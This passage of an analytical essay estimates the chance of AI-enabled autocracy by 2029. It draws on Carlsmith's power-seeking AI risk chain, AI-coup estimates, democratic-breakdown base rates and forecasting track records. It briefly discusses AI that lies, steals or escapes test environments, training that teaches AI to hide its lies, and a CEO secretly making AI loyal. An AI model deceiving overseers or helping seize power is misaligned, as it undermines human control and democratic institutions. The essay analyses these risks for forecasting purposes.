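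Carlsmith gives reasons that could support either number for the fifth stage. A weak AI that lies, steals money or escapes from a test environment gives people a warning while they can still switch it off. They might respond with product recalls, new laws or treaties. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and societies have refrained from cloning people. But emissions remain a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. Penalising an AI for lying may also teach it to tell only lies that nobody detects. Warnings would then become rarer as the danger grew, and people might think they had fixed the fault.

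Progress in AI since 2023 doesn't settle the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. Someone who now treats the first two stages as certain gets about 10% from Carlsmith's remaining figures and 0.3% from the superforecasters'. Evidence about how governments, companies and voters respond to AI accidents would do far more to narrow the gap.

### How multiplying goes wrong

The superforecasters' median estimate for the whole chain was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual stages. Some of that gap may come from using medians. If one forecaster gives two stages 20% and 80%, another gives them 80% and 20%, and a third gives both 20%, their products are 16%, 16% and 4%. The median product is then 16%, but the median for each stage is 20%, and those two medians multiply to only 4%.

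The rest of the gap could come from a bias that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 2% chance. Six stages at 50% each do multiply to just under 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable in advance, but objects to the probabilities assigned to the later stages. By Silver's reasoning, a Trump who had already survived four of the six stages would still have had only a 25% chance of surviving the last two. But a candidate who gets that far has already proved many of the original doubts wrong, so his chances at the next stage should be higher. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky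 as saying that the main mistake is multiplying absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones.

This mistake can be large when one hidden cause affects several stages. Suppose a takeover requires a company to keep its best AI to itself, ministries to replace their staff with AI, and the army to field loyal robots. There is a 30% chance of very fast AI progress, which would give each development a 60% chance instead of 5%, and the three are otherwise independent. Each development then has an overall probability of 21.5%, and a forecaster who multiplied the three probabilities together would get 1%. The correct probability is 6.5%, almost all of it from the case where progress is very fast. A forecaster who conditioned properly would assign 51% to the second development given the first, and 59% to the third given the first two.

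Correlation between stages can also lower the product of their probabilities. If AI does a trillion dollars of damage, governments may shut down the most dangerous systems, making the next stage less likely than if the trouble had stayed hidden. The superforecasters' 5% makes most sense on this view. Whether correlation raises or lowers the overall probability depends on whether an early stage mainly reveals that AI is powerful or mainly provokes people into acting.

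Reluctance to give extreme probabilities causes a separate problem. If six steps each have a 90% chance, the whole sequence has a 53% chance. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 75% instead gets 18%, and would get even less with ten steps. Anyone can therefore make an outcome look unlikely by splitting it into more steps.

A product can also come out too low because it leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith calls his 5% a lower bound for this reason. For example, people might build power-seeking AI out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second stage. Listing too many routes can make the estimate too high. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each give an 18% chance that at least one succeeds, and few people would confidently put an outlandish route at 0.01% when 2% already seems low. Several of the ten may also be the same scenario with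 a different perpetrator.

These problems don't make multiplying the steps a worse method than estimating the total directly. As Carlsmith points out, some outcomes require many things to happen, and a forecaster who estimates the total directly may overlook some of them. He checked his own figures by rewriting the argument with fewer premises and by reversing it to estimate the chance that things go well. When multiplying and estimating directly give results that differ by a factor of five, as they did for the superforecasters, at least one of the estimates needs rechecking.

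### Newer estimates of rule by a few

Carlsmith's chain of estimates ends with AI systems in charge. More recent estimates cover the case in which a very small number of people stay in charge of the AI.

The most detailed estimate is the 23% that nonplus published through Forethought in November 2026. It is the probability of control by fewer than 25 people, given obedient superintelligence this century. The figure is the sum of estimates for separate routes, which come from a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an existing autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that depend on a company leader alone come to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see the company growing too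 powerful and has the means to stop it.

The first of those large routes would not count toward the autocracy question used here, which is whether a large democracy will fall. China could dominate the world's AI in 2029 without any democracy falling.

In the July 2025 Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson, a Forethought researcher, guessed that the United States had about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. Without AI, he would have said perhaps 2%, based on existing political trends. He pointed to fast progress, companies under almost no regulation and a president whom other institutions were doing little to restrain.

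When the interviewer then asked about five years, Davidson gave no number but said there was a risk, only because AI might automate AI research. In the scenario he could not rule out, that happens within three years, a few people control superintelligent AI a year later, and democracy falls a year after that. Counting from July 2025, the final step comes in mid-2030, half a year after the deadline used here. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date for automated research would move the sequence up to about a year earlier, so that it ends in 2029.

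In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (October 2025), members of the same group, AI Futures Project, estimate the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator. Their estimates range from 2% to 20%, assuming that no AI takeover happens first, and would be higher if rule by a small group also counted. The accompanying story assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want but that nobody can reliably check what goals it has. The project acknowledges a tension between these assumptions, because a chief executive who can't inspect the AI's goals can't be sure it is loyal either. The story also assumes that one company is well ahead of its rivals and has a power-hungry chief executive.

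The 8% from nonplus falls inside this range, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the people behind these estimates read and advise each other. The AI Futures Project drew heavily on Forethought's work on coups and thanked Davidson for his comments. Carlsmith noticed a similar problem in his own case, since the people he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected" for being worried about it. He also suspected that pictures of the future as specific as his usually turn out wrong. Both doubts apply at least as strongly to an estimate of the chance that a chief executive becomes a dictator.

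### From a long horizon to the end of 2029

None of these numbers is a forecast for the next three years. Each covers a much longer period or has no stated period, and most depend on conditions that may not hold.

The simplest conversion spreads the risk evenly. If Davidson's 10% reflects a constant annual hazard over 30 years, the hazard is 0.35% a year, and the risk over three years is

1 − 0.9^(3/30), or about 1.0%.

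The same method converts Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%, spread over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, to about 0.3% for three years, and his later estimate of 10% to about 0.6%.

An even spread fits this danger poorly, though, given Davidson's own reasoning. He described a sharp change once AI can entirely replace officials and soldiers, and he expected the danger to pass if societies get through it with AI systems that uphold the balance of power. That implies little risk from AI before some threshold of capability, a dangerous period after it, and then relative safety.

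The table assumes that the whole 10% risk falls within a fixed period after the threshold. It shows the risk by the end of 2029 for different threshold dates, with a long and a short dangerous period. The last row assumes a 25% chance of each of the two early dates and a 50% chance that the threshold comes later.

| AI reaches the threshold | Dangerous period lasts ten years | Dangerous period lasts three years |
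|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| July 2029 | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| After 2029 | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted average | 0.7% | 2.1% |

The averages fall on either side of the 1.0% from the even spread, but they combine very different situations. Someone who became sure that AI would reach the threshold in January 2028 should multiply their estimate by about three, and someone who became sure that AI would not reach it before 2030 should lower theirs to the small risk that exists without AI. In this calculation, the estimate depends more on the date of the threshold than on the original 10%.

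If plotters need a year after the threshold to install their AI and prepare, the weighted averages fall to 0.3% and 0.9%, because a threshold reached in July 2029 no longer leaves them any time. Davidson's estimate covers only the United States. Including the other large democracies would raise the result, while requiring that AI was indispensable would lower it.

The 23% from nonplus assumes that superintelligence arrives and obeys its controllers, so it has to be multiplied by the probability of both. As an illustration, suppose superintelligence has a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance of then obeying its controllers, and a fifth of the eventual takeovers happen within the following year. Multiplying the 23% by these three numbers gives about 0.6%. If half of those takeovers start from a country that is already an autocracy, the figure for a large democracy is about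 0.3%.

But this is a chain of guesses, and it is open to the same mistake that Yudkowsky found in Silver's. If superintelligence arrives by 2028, governments will have had very little time to prepare, so 23% may be too low in that case, and takeovers may come sooner. It would be defensible to raise the 23% to 40%, and the share that happens within a year from a fifth to a half. Together, these changes quadruple the result to about 1.3%.

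The AI Futures Project's estimate of 2% to 20% assumes that AI does not take over, so to remove that condition, it has to be multiplied by the chance of no takeover. The range becomes 1.4% to 14% if the chance of takeover is 30%, and 0.4% to 4% if it is 80%. The project gave no date, so readers have to judge how much of the risk falls within three years. Someone who gives AI takeover a 30% chance and thinks a sixth of the danger from chief executives falls before 2030 would arrive at 0.2% to 2.3% for that period. Readers who share the group's short timelines would put more of the danger before 2030.

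Some of that danger might also be invisible at the deadline. In the AI Futures Project's story, the chief executive secretly makes the company's AI loyal to him in August 2027, and from then on his victory is nearly certain. Voters still elect a president in 2028 and Congress still passes laws, but the new president, who has close ties to the chief executive, makes him a special adviser and gradually becomes a figurehead. An observer checking the autocracy criteria on 31 December 2029 would probably find an elected government that had not defied any court, and would conclude that the criteria had not been met.

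## How often democracies have fallen

Estimates like Carlsmith's and Davidson's rest on judgement, but researchers can count past breakdowns of democracy. Several datasets record when each one happened, who caused it, and how rich and how old the democracy was. These counts give a base rate for losing a democracy by ordinary means, and anyone forecasting the effect of AI should explain why they expect a higher or lower rate.

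### Coups and takeovers from inside

The *Coup d'État Project*, from the University of Illinois's Cline Center, lists 1,161 coup events from 1945 to early 2026. Plotters took power in 472 and tried but failed in 408. The other 281 were conspiracies that never reached an attempt. On average, there were about six successful coups a year, and slightly more than half of the attempts succeeded.

Few of the successful coups overthrew democracies. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) lists democratic breakdowns under several definitions. Under one, from the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, a country is a democracy if it holds competitive elections in which virtually all adults can vote. By that definition, coups ended a democracy 53 times between 1945 and 2019. Twenty of these coups were in Latin America and the Caribbean, 17 in Africa, 13 in Asia and the Pacific, and one each in Greece,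 Lebanon and Turkey.

Elected leaders can also end a democracy, usually by abolishing or rigging elections. Treisman separates these cases from coups using the political scientist Milan Svolik's definitions. By the Lexical Index's definition, coups ended 17 democracies in the 1960s and incumbents ended two. From 2000 to 2019, coups ended 11 and incumbents ended 22. Treisman attributes this reversal mainly to a steep fall in the number of coups, because incumbents have not been ending democracies at a historically unusual rate.

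In a country like the United States or Germany, history suggests that the head of government is a greater threat to democracy than a general is. Nonplus's estimates suggest the same.

### What happens once a decline begins

Incumbents tend to erode democracy slowly, but their opponents often still fail to stop them. Vanessa Boese and colleagues counted 96 episodes of backsliding in 64 democracies between 1900 and 2019, and few of those democracies avoided breakdown once the decline had begun.

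V-Dem's latest annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), lists 44 countries that were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025. Of these, 28 were democracies when their decline started, and 15 of those democracies have already broken down. The final share that break down could be higher, since V-Dem identified eight of the 13 survivors as declining only this year or last. It could also be lower, because countries that recover drop off the list. South Korea left it this year after defeating its president's attempt to impose martial law in 2024.

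Nord and colleagues also report that countries eventually reversed about 70% of the declines in the current global wave. The two figures are compatible because some countries recover after a breakdown. Mauritius, for example, fell just below V-Dem's threshold for democracy in 2023, the opposition won the 2024 election, and by 2025 it was a democracy again.

The list of 28 is a poor reference class for a rich country because it groups Britain with Mali and Niger. Seven European Union members, the United Kingdom and the United States are among the 44 countries in decline. Of these nine, only Hungary has become an autocracy, but several of the others have been declining for less than five years. Hungary took eight years, from Viktor Orbán's return to power in 2010 to its reclassification in 2018, and Mexico took six from the election of Andrés Manuel López Obrador. At that pace, a leader who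 started in 2027 would not finish by the 2029 deadline, so the democracies most likely to fall by then are those already in decline. However, decline can be much faster. El Salvador's score fell between 2019 and 2021 at a speed that V-Dem otherwise records almost only after military coups.

### A model of democratic survival

Treisman estimated the risk for individual countries with a survival model, which insurers use to estimate a customer's chance of dying in the coming year. The model compares the years in which a democracy ended with all the other years in which a country was a democracy, to identify the characteristics associated with ending.

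Treisman's main inputs were a country's income per person, economic growth, years as a democracy, number of earlier breakdowns, and democracy score the year before. He also included whether it had a president, how democratic its neighbours were, whether the Cold War was over, and whether democracies were growing faster than dictatorships. He ran the model separately for each definition of democracy. One definition comes from Polity, a project that scores countries from -10 to 10 and counts 6 or above as a democracy.

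In the Polity data, doubling a country's income is associated with a hazard of democratic breakdown about a third lower, and each extra percentage point of growth is associated with a hazard 8% lower. Each past breakdown multiplies the hazard by more than four. Long experience of democracy protects a country under most of the definitions. Economic inequality had no clear effect, although many scholars consider it dangerous to democracy.

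Treisman tested the model by fitting it to data up to 2017, then using each country's 2018 figures to rank countries by their risk for 2019 and 2020. V-Dem recorded seven electoral democracies becoming autocracies in those two years, and four were among the 20 countries the model had ranked most at risk. Another four countries lost the status of liberal democracy, and all four were in the model's top 20 for that risk. A machine-learning system with about 450 variables had identified three of the seven and three of the four.

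This test is lenient because there are only thirty-odd liberal democracies, so 20 names drawn at random would include all four about one time in eight. Treisman also ran a harder test, using only income and the strength of the state, with data up to 1999, to predict how many democracies would fail between 2000 and 2018. The model predicted 22 failures for Polity, and there were 22. It predicted 30 for the Lexical Index, and there were 31. For V-Dem it predicted 19, but there were 40. Adding more inputs raised the V-Dem prediction to 46, so the forecast is too sensitive to the choice of inputs to be precise.

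Treisman's 2021 draft gives the annual hazards below for a country with the characteristics of the United States. The last column shows the equivalent hazards over three years.

| What counts as a breakdown | Hazard per year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Polity score falls below 6 | 0.0004 | 0.12% |
| V-Dem no longer counts the country as a democracy | 0.0007 | 0.21% |
| Freedom House, a US organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, no longer calls it "free" | 0.006 | 1.8% |

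In the Polity data, Germany in 1932 was 115 times as likely to lose its democracy as the United States in 2018, and Chile in 1972 was 234 times as likely. Of the democracies that failed, Greece in 1949 had the lowest estimated hazard, at nearly five times the American figure. The US economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year for the country's risk to match Chile's in 1972. Treisman published a later version in 2023, and Gupta's *Is U.S. democracy in decline?* reports the same conclusion from it, that the odds of the United States becoming an autocracy are extremely low.

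### How far to trust such small numbers

Treisman warns against taking the exact figures too seriously. Two centuries of data can't support an estimate as low as the one based on the Lexical Index's definition, which puts the American hazard at 0.0000002 a year, or one breakdown in five million years.

The model produces such numbers because the United States lies outside the range of past failures. Leaving aside foreign occupation, no democracy in the draft's data had broken down with an income per person above about $26,000, or after lasting more than 52 years. American income per person was $55,000 in 2018. The model therefore extends a curve beyond any observed breakdown, and a slightly different curve would give a very different answer.

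A cruder method does not use the curve. Suppose rich, old democracies have gone a combined 1,000 country-years without a breakdown. If their true risk of breakdown were 0.3% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none, so the record could not firmly rule out a risk that high. Over three years, that risk comes to 0.9%, more than four times Treisman's figure on V-Dem's definition. A careful reader of the same history could reasonably put the three-year risk for the United States anywhere from about 0.1% to 1%.

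The record for the richest democracy to fail has also been broken. In 1997 Adam Przeworski and colleagues found that no democracy had ever failed above the income Argentina had reached before its 1976 coup. Kaufman, in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, puts that income at $35,966 in 2025 dollars, compared with $89,678 for the United States today. By the time of Treisman's draft, Hungary had replaced Argentina as the richest case.

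The model also includes little information about what a country's leaders are doing. If a president starts ignoring the courts, the estimated hazard changes only after the country's democracy score has dropped. Treisman left out politicians' respect for democratic norms because few datasets measure it. He re-examined the most systematic study of it he could find, which covered Latin America. Its result depended on Argentina and Uruguay, where the actors hostile to democracy included the army.

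### The United States since 2025

Events since Treisman's draft have been a harder test of the model than those he ran himself. In 2025, the United States lost V-Dem's classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell more that year than in any other since 1789, and its world rank dropped from 20th to 51st. Orbán took more than four years to bring about a decline of that size in Hungary.

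Most of the damage was to the limits on presidential power. V-Dem's measure of how well the legislature constrains the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in over a century. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025 while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them on minor matters. He also dismissed the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies.

Other organisations recorded a much smaller change. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* compares V-Dem's scores with those of Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU).

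| Index | 2024 | 2025 | Category in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem liberal democracy index (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.57 | Electoral democracy |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 84 | 81 | Free |
| EIU (0 to 10) | 7.85 | 7.65 | Flawed democracy |

Whether the base rate failed for the United States depends on the definition of breakdown. By V-Dem's and Freedom House's definitions, American democracy did not break down, as Treisman's model predicted. This is only slight evidence for the model, because a forecaster who had given the United States a 10% chance of breakdown would also have expected its democracy to survive.

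The model failed badly on Polity's definition. Polity cut the American score to 5 in 2020, below its threshold for a democracy, and wrote in January 2025 that the country "lies at the cusp of autocracy". If that coding is right, an event with a yearly probability of one in 2,500 happened two years after the date of the estimate. Treisman replies that the 2020 downgrade broke Polity's own rules. Polity's reasoning in 2025, as quoted by Victor in *The US is No Longer a Democracy. Will It Stay That Way?*, was partly that Trump had returned to office after criminal indictments and convictions, which concerns who won the election more than whether it was fair. These are reasons to doubt Polity's coding. But the event's low probability under the model is not enough reason to reject the coding, because then no evidence could count against the model.

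The United States' loss of liberal status is harder to dismiss. In the draft's data, the richest country to lose that status previously was Poland, with an income of $25,000, and the one that had held it longest was Portugal, at 44 years. The United States was more than twice as rich as Poland and had held the status longer than Portugal, so at this lower threshold wealth and age did not give the protection that past cases suggested.

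Losing liberal status is also far more common than losing democracy. Four of thirty-odd countries lost it in 2019 and 2020, a rate of about 6% a year, or 17% over three years. Rachel Beatty Riedl, a political scientist who studies backsliding, told Gupta that Treisman looks only at the death of democracies, which is very rare. Her team found statistically significant declines since 1990 in 38 of 202 countries, roughly half of which were above the income level that scholars had thought would protect them. In a talk summarised in *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, from Stanford's Europe Center, Treisman called an American breakdown extremely unlikely but an erosion in the quality of its democracy "still quite plausible".

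Alarmed forecasters have made errors too. In March 2025 Staffan Lindberg, then V-Dem's director, warned in *U.S. could lose democracy status, says global watchdog* that if things continued as they were, the United States would not score as a democracy in the next year's data. A year later it still did. V-Dem's method made that outcome more likely, however, because its experts rate election quality only in election years. The 2025 score therefore used their ratings of the 2024 election, which limited how far it could fall before Americans voted again.

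### The midterm elections as a test

In November 2026, American voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. Landers (2026), in *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress*, describes the majorities as the party's largest in decades. Trump promised to use his veto but also to work with Democrats.

Przeworski defines democracy as a system in which governments lose elections. The United States has just passed the main test under that definition, even though the Justice Department had demanded voter records from nearly every state and sued 24 that refused. Trump had also tried to change the voting rules by executive order, but the courts blocked many of the provisions.

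The result should change a forecast, and a likelihood ratio shows roughly how much. Suppose someone thought in October that there was a 10% chance the government had already made itself impossible to vote out. If the opposition had an 80% chance of winning both houses in a working democracy and a 15% chance otherwise, the result lowers that 10% to about 2%. These percentages are invented, but the 15% shouldn't be replaced with zero, because oppositions do sometimes win under autocratic governments, as in Mauritius.

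But the presidency was not on the ballot. A president who loses Congress keeps the executive branch, and one who wants to govern without Congress has more reason to do so once the other party controls it. The harder test comes in November 2028 and January 2029, both before the deadline, when the country is due to elect and inaugurate a new president. V-Dem's research on recoveries is mildly encouraging, since most happen around the end of the first electoral cycle after a decline begins.

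### Do expert ratings exaggerate the decline?

The EIU and V-Dem also disagree about the rest of the world. Food Logistics' *U.S. Democracy Deteriorates Following President Trump's Inauguration* reports that scores in the EIU's 2025 index stabilised after eight years of decline. Almost three quarters of countries held steady or improved, but the United States declined. In V-Dem's data for the same year, 44 countries were declining and 18 were improving.

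Part of the gap comes from what each organisation counts. V-Dem looks for declines that build up over several years, so a country can hold steady in 2025 and stay on its list. The size of the decline also depends on whether countries are weighted by population. V-Dem's score for the average country is 10% below its 2012 peak, but the score for the average person is 30% below its 2003 peak, largely because some of the countries that declined are very populous. An estimate of how often democracies fall should count each country equally, which shows the smaller decline.

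Researchers also disagree about whether V-Dem's expert ratings are biased. V-Dem asks scholars to rate such things as whether officials are impartial and whether the executive respects the constitution. As Gupta recounts, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng suspected that years of gloomy news coverage had made the raters harsher. Little and Meng examined measures that need less judgement, including how often governments lose elections, and found no clear evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy. V-Dem's researchers answered that they had looked for this bias and found little or none.

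Little and Meng's measures have a weakness too. A government that frightens newspaper owners and deprives the opposition of money may win an honestly counted vote, and election results alone would not show this. Some of what the experts rated for the United States in 2025 can be counted, such as executive orders and dismissed inspectors, and so doesn't depend on their mood. The size of the decline is less certain. On a common 100-point scale, V-Dem's score fell by 18 points, Freedom House's by three and the EIU's by two. V-Dem's index gives heavy weight to the checks on the executive that Trump weakened most, but differences in what the indices measure are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The safest conclusion is that American democracy deteriorated markedly in 2025, though nobody can say precisely by how much.

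Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that surveys experts several times a year, had already found a slight improvement in U.S. democracy by early 2026, according to The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible Score*.

The dispute matters to the autocracy question because one of the question's conditions depends on V-Dem's data. If V-Dem's raters are too harsh, a country near the threshold could be classified as an autocracy without much change in how it is governed. V-Dem also recalculates past years with each edition. Gupta, writing in 2024, gave the American score for 2023 as 0.77, and the current edition has 0.79. A revision of that size could change the outcome in a borderline case. The question's other conditions, such as defying a final court ruling, reduce this risk.

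### A base rate for large democracies

The autocracy question covers every democracy with at least 50 million people, so Treisman's hazard for the United States alone is not the right number to use. By V-Dem's definition, there are roughly ten such democracies. Seven are rich: the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and South Korea. About three are poorer, and Brazil is the largest of these.

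The group used to include India, Indonesia and Mexico. V-Dem has classed India as an autocracy since 2017, and Indonesia and Mexico since 2024. Three breakdowns in roughly 110 country-years is a rate of about 2.7% a year. If each of the ten remaining countries faced that risk, the chance that at least one would fall within three years would be 56%. If each faced the 0.07% annual risk that Treisman estimated for the United States, the chance would be 2%.

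Neither figure suits the whole group, because all three breakdowns happened in countries much poorer than the seven rich democracies. If the annual risk of breakdown is 0.07% for each of the seven and 3% for each of the three poorer countries, the chance of at least one breakdown is about 25%, nearly all of it from the poorer three. The 3% is a rough judgement based on very few cases, and starting the count in the year India fell makes the recent past look worse than a longer period would. Brazil also stopped its decline in 2022, when voters removed Jair Bolsonaro, whom the courts later convicted of attempting a coup.

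A 25% chance of some large democracy falling is much higher than most people would guess from how safe democracy is in the United States, but it is far from a 25% chance of AI autocracy. Elected leaders with loyal parties brought down democracy in India, Indonesia and Mexico without needing AI. They used familiar methods, such as pressure on the media and the courts.

### What the record can say about AI

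In every case in these datasets, rulers needed other people's cooperation. The argument for AI-enabled coups is that AI may change this. The historical record can't show whether that argument is right, but it does show which past patterns would be least reliable if it were.

Wealth is the clearest example. Treisman attributes the survival of rich democracies to educated, well-connected citizens who can keep watch on their leaders and resist a seizure of power. If AI weakened their ability to resist, high incomes would protect democracy less, but the model's estimates would not reflect the change. The problem is worse for growth. If AI raised a country's growth rate by ten percentage points, the country's estimated hazard in the Polity version of the model would fall by more than half, even if all the new income went to the owners of a few companies.

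Oil is the closest thing in the data to wealth that doesn't depend on citizens' work. Under Freedom House's definition, a tenfold rise in oil and gas income per person is associated with about twice the hazard of democratic breakdown. Under the other definitions, the effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These results modestly support the comparison between oil and AI, but they suggest the hazard would perhaps double, while the more alarming AI forecasts require it to rise at least tenfold. AI could have a larger effect than oil if it also replaced soldiers.

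The model has no input for technology. In an interview published by the European Center for Populism Studies as *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, Treisman himself pointed to alliances between populist leaders and the owners of technology platforms, which can weaken independent sources of information without open censorship.

The historical rates are still a sensible starting point for estimating the risk that an elected leader uses AI to speed up an ordinary takeover, because before 2030 such a leader will probably still depend on human officials, judges and police. The rates are much less useful for a coup in which machines do the soldiers' work. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but the soldiers did not stop legislators from getting in and voting the decree down within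 hours. In the datasets, South Korea counts as a rich democracy that survived, but it survived partly because the troops were people who could hesitate to carry out their orders.

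## How past predictions of social upheaval turned out

Anyone who expects AI to break the historical pattern is predicting an unprecedented upheaval. People have long made such predictions. The deadlines for many of those made before 2020 have passed, and most of the confident ones failed. But experts have also been wrong when they confidently ruled something out, and some of the largest upheavals of the twentieth century surprised nearly everyone.

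### Testing the experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of political forecasting. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) recounts that, as the youngest member of a committee discussing Soviet intentions, he noticed that renowned experts contradicted one another and never changed their minds in response to counterarguments. Over the next 20 years he collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years of experience in their fields.

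Experts in the project that became Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* typically divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or strengthening it at the next election. According to a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events that experts had given little or no chance happened, and more than a quarter of the events they had called certain did not.

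An expert's claim that AI autocracy by 2029 is certain, or that it is impossible, deserves much less confidence than the expert expresses. But Tetlock's 15% figure can't be used as the chance of an AI autocracy that experts call impossible. His questions had three possible outcomes, so each outcome happened a third of the time on average, and many were ordinary things such as slow growth or lost seats. An event that has never happened has a much lower base rate.

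Tetlock also found that experts who explained everything with one big idea made worse forecasts than those who drew on many, especially on long-range questions in their own field. The AI debate has such people on both sides, including some who are sure that machines will soon design better machines and others who are sure that society always absorbs technology slowly.

The project's experts did better than chance, but they struggled to beat people from other fields, or a simple rule that things would keep happening as often as before. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, reject the summary journalists often give, that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

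### Looking 25 years ahead

The 2024 paper scores some much longer-range forecasts that Tetlock had collected as a side project. A group of 13 people in 1988 and another of 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would move or regions would secede. The last forecast periods ended in 2022.

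Specialists in nuclear proliferation did well. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country went nuclear and 9% to the cases in which it didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. When the specialists thought a country more likely than not to go nuclear by a certain date, they were wrong 23% of the time, and the others 45%. The specialists had no advantage on questions about borders.

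This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast political change decades ahead, but Tetlock and colleagues admit that they favoured the forecasters by choosing slow-moving questions with known causes. In 1997, for example, a forecaster could see that North Korea had a weapons programme and Iceland did not. AI autocracy is probably more like the border questions, because it depends on what leaders and soldiers decide in a crisis, and nobody has had the chance to learn from earlier cases.

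The forecasters also raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer, which affects the conversion of long-range estimates into three-year ones. A constant risk of 10% over five years comes to 41% over 25 years, but people who gave 10% for five years typically gave well below 41% for 25. If someone says 10% for five years and 20% for 25, spreading the 20% evenly gives only 4.4% for the first five years, less than half their direct estimate. Converting Davidson's 10% over 30 years into 1% over three could understate his near-term worry in the same way.

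### Scoring the futurists

Tetlock's experts answered questions that someone else had written carefully, whereas futurists choose their own and usually leave them vague. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that imprecise wording makes old long-range forecasts hard to score, and that the data needed to check even a precise forecast may no longer exist.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky describes an attempt to score past forecasters without selecting those who had turned out to be right. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had asked how well earlier thinkers predicted the future. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their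 non-fiction and scored hundreds of predictions, nearly all of them about events at least 30 years ahead.

Of the unambiguous predictions, 44% came true. Arb also separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about its effects on the economy or culture. The table below comes from subtracting one set from the other.

| | What technology could do | How it would affect the economy or culture |
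|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers were better at predicting machines than at predicting what people would do with them. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 telephones would have screens for reading documents and only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. A forecast of AI autocracy is right only if both kinds of prediction are right, and its political part is the kind these writers were worse at.

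These percentages are rough, partly because most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb assigned dates based on each writer's usual time horizon, so a prediction marked correct may have come true decades earlier or later than its author expected. The scorers also had to interpret loose wording. For example, they initially accepted Heinlein's claim that one electronic brain would control all aircraft, but changed their minds after a reader objected.

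Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold technological forecasts, is the clearest example of how much the scorer's leniency matters. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 127 correct or nearly correct predictions out of 147, or 86%. Taking each prediction on the list Diamandis relied on as written gives about 7%. Karnofsky reports a less extreme result from two separate assessments of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. Those for 2009 were true about as often as false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one.

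There is better evidence that past forecasters were overconfident than that they were ignorant. About 45% of the predictions in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, a celebrated work of professional futurism from 1967, were right. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied such forecasts for Open Philanthropy, thought Kahn and Wiener had written as though they were 90–95% sure. Karnofsky considers 40–50% a respectable rate for interesting predictions, and it may be, but a reader who shared Kahn and Wiener's confidence would have been badly misled.

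### Dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions, dating back to 1950, of when machines would match human intelligence. They reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and those had looked just like the others when people made them.

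A date 20 years off is close enough to make the work seem important but too distant for anyone to hold the author to it. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a less charitable theory, that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory failed because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the author's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' dates were no different from anyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, and they agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Kurzweil and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by who had made them, 54% of people working specifically on human-level AI chose a date 10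 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers.

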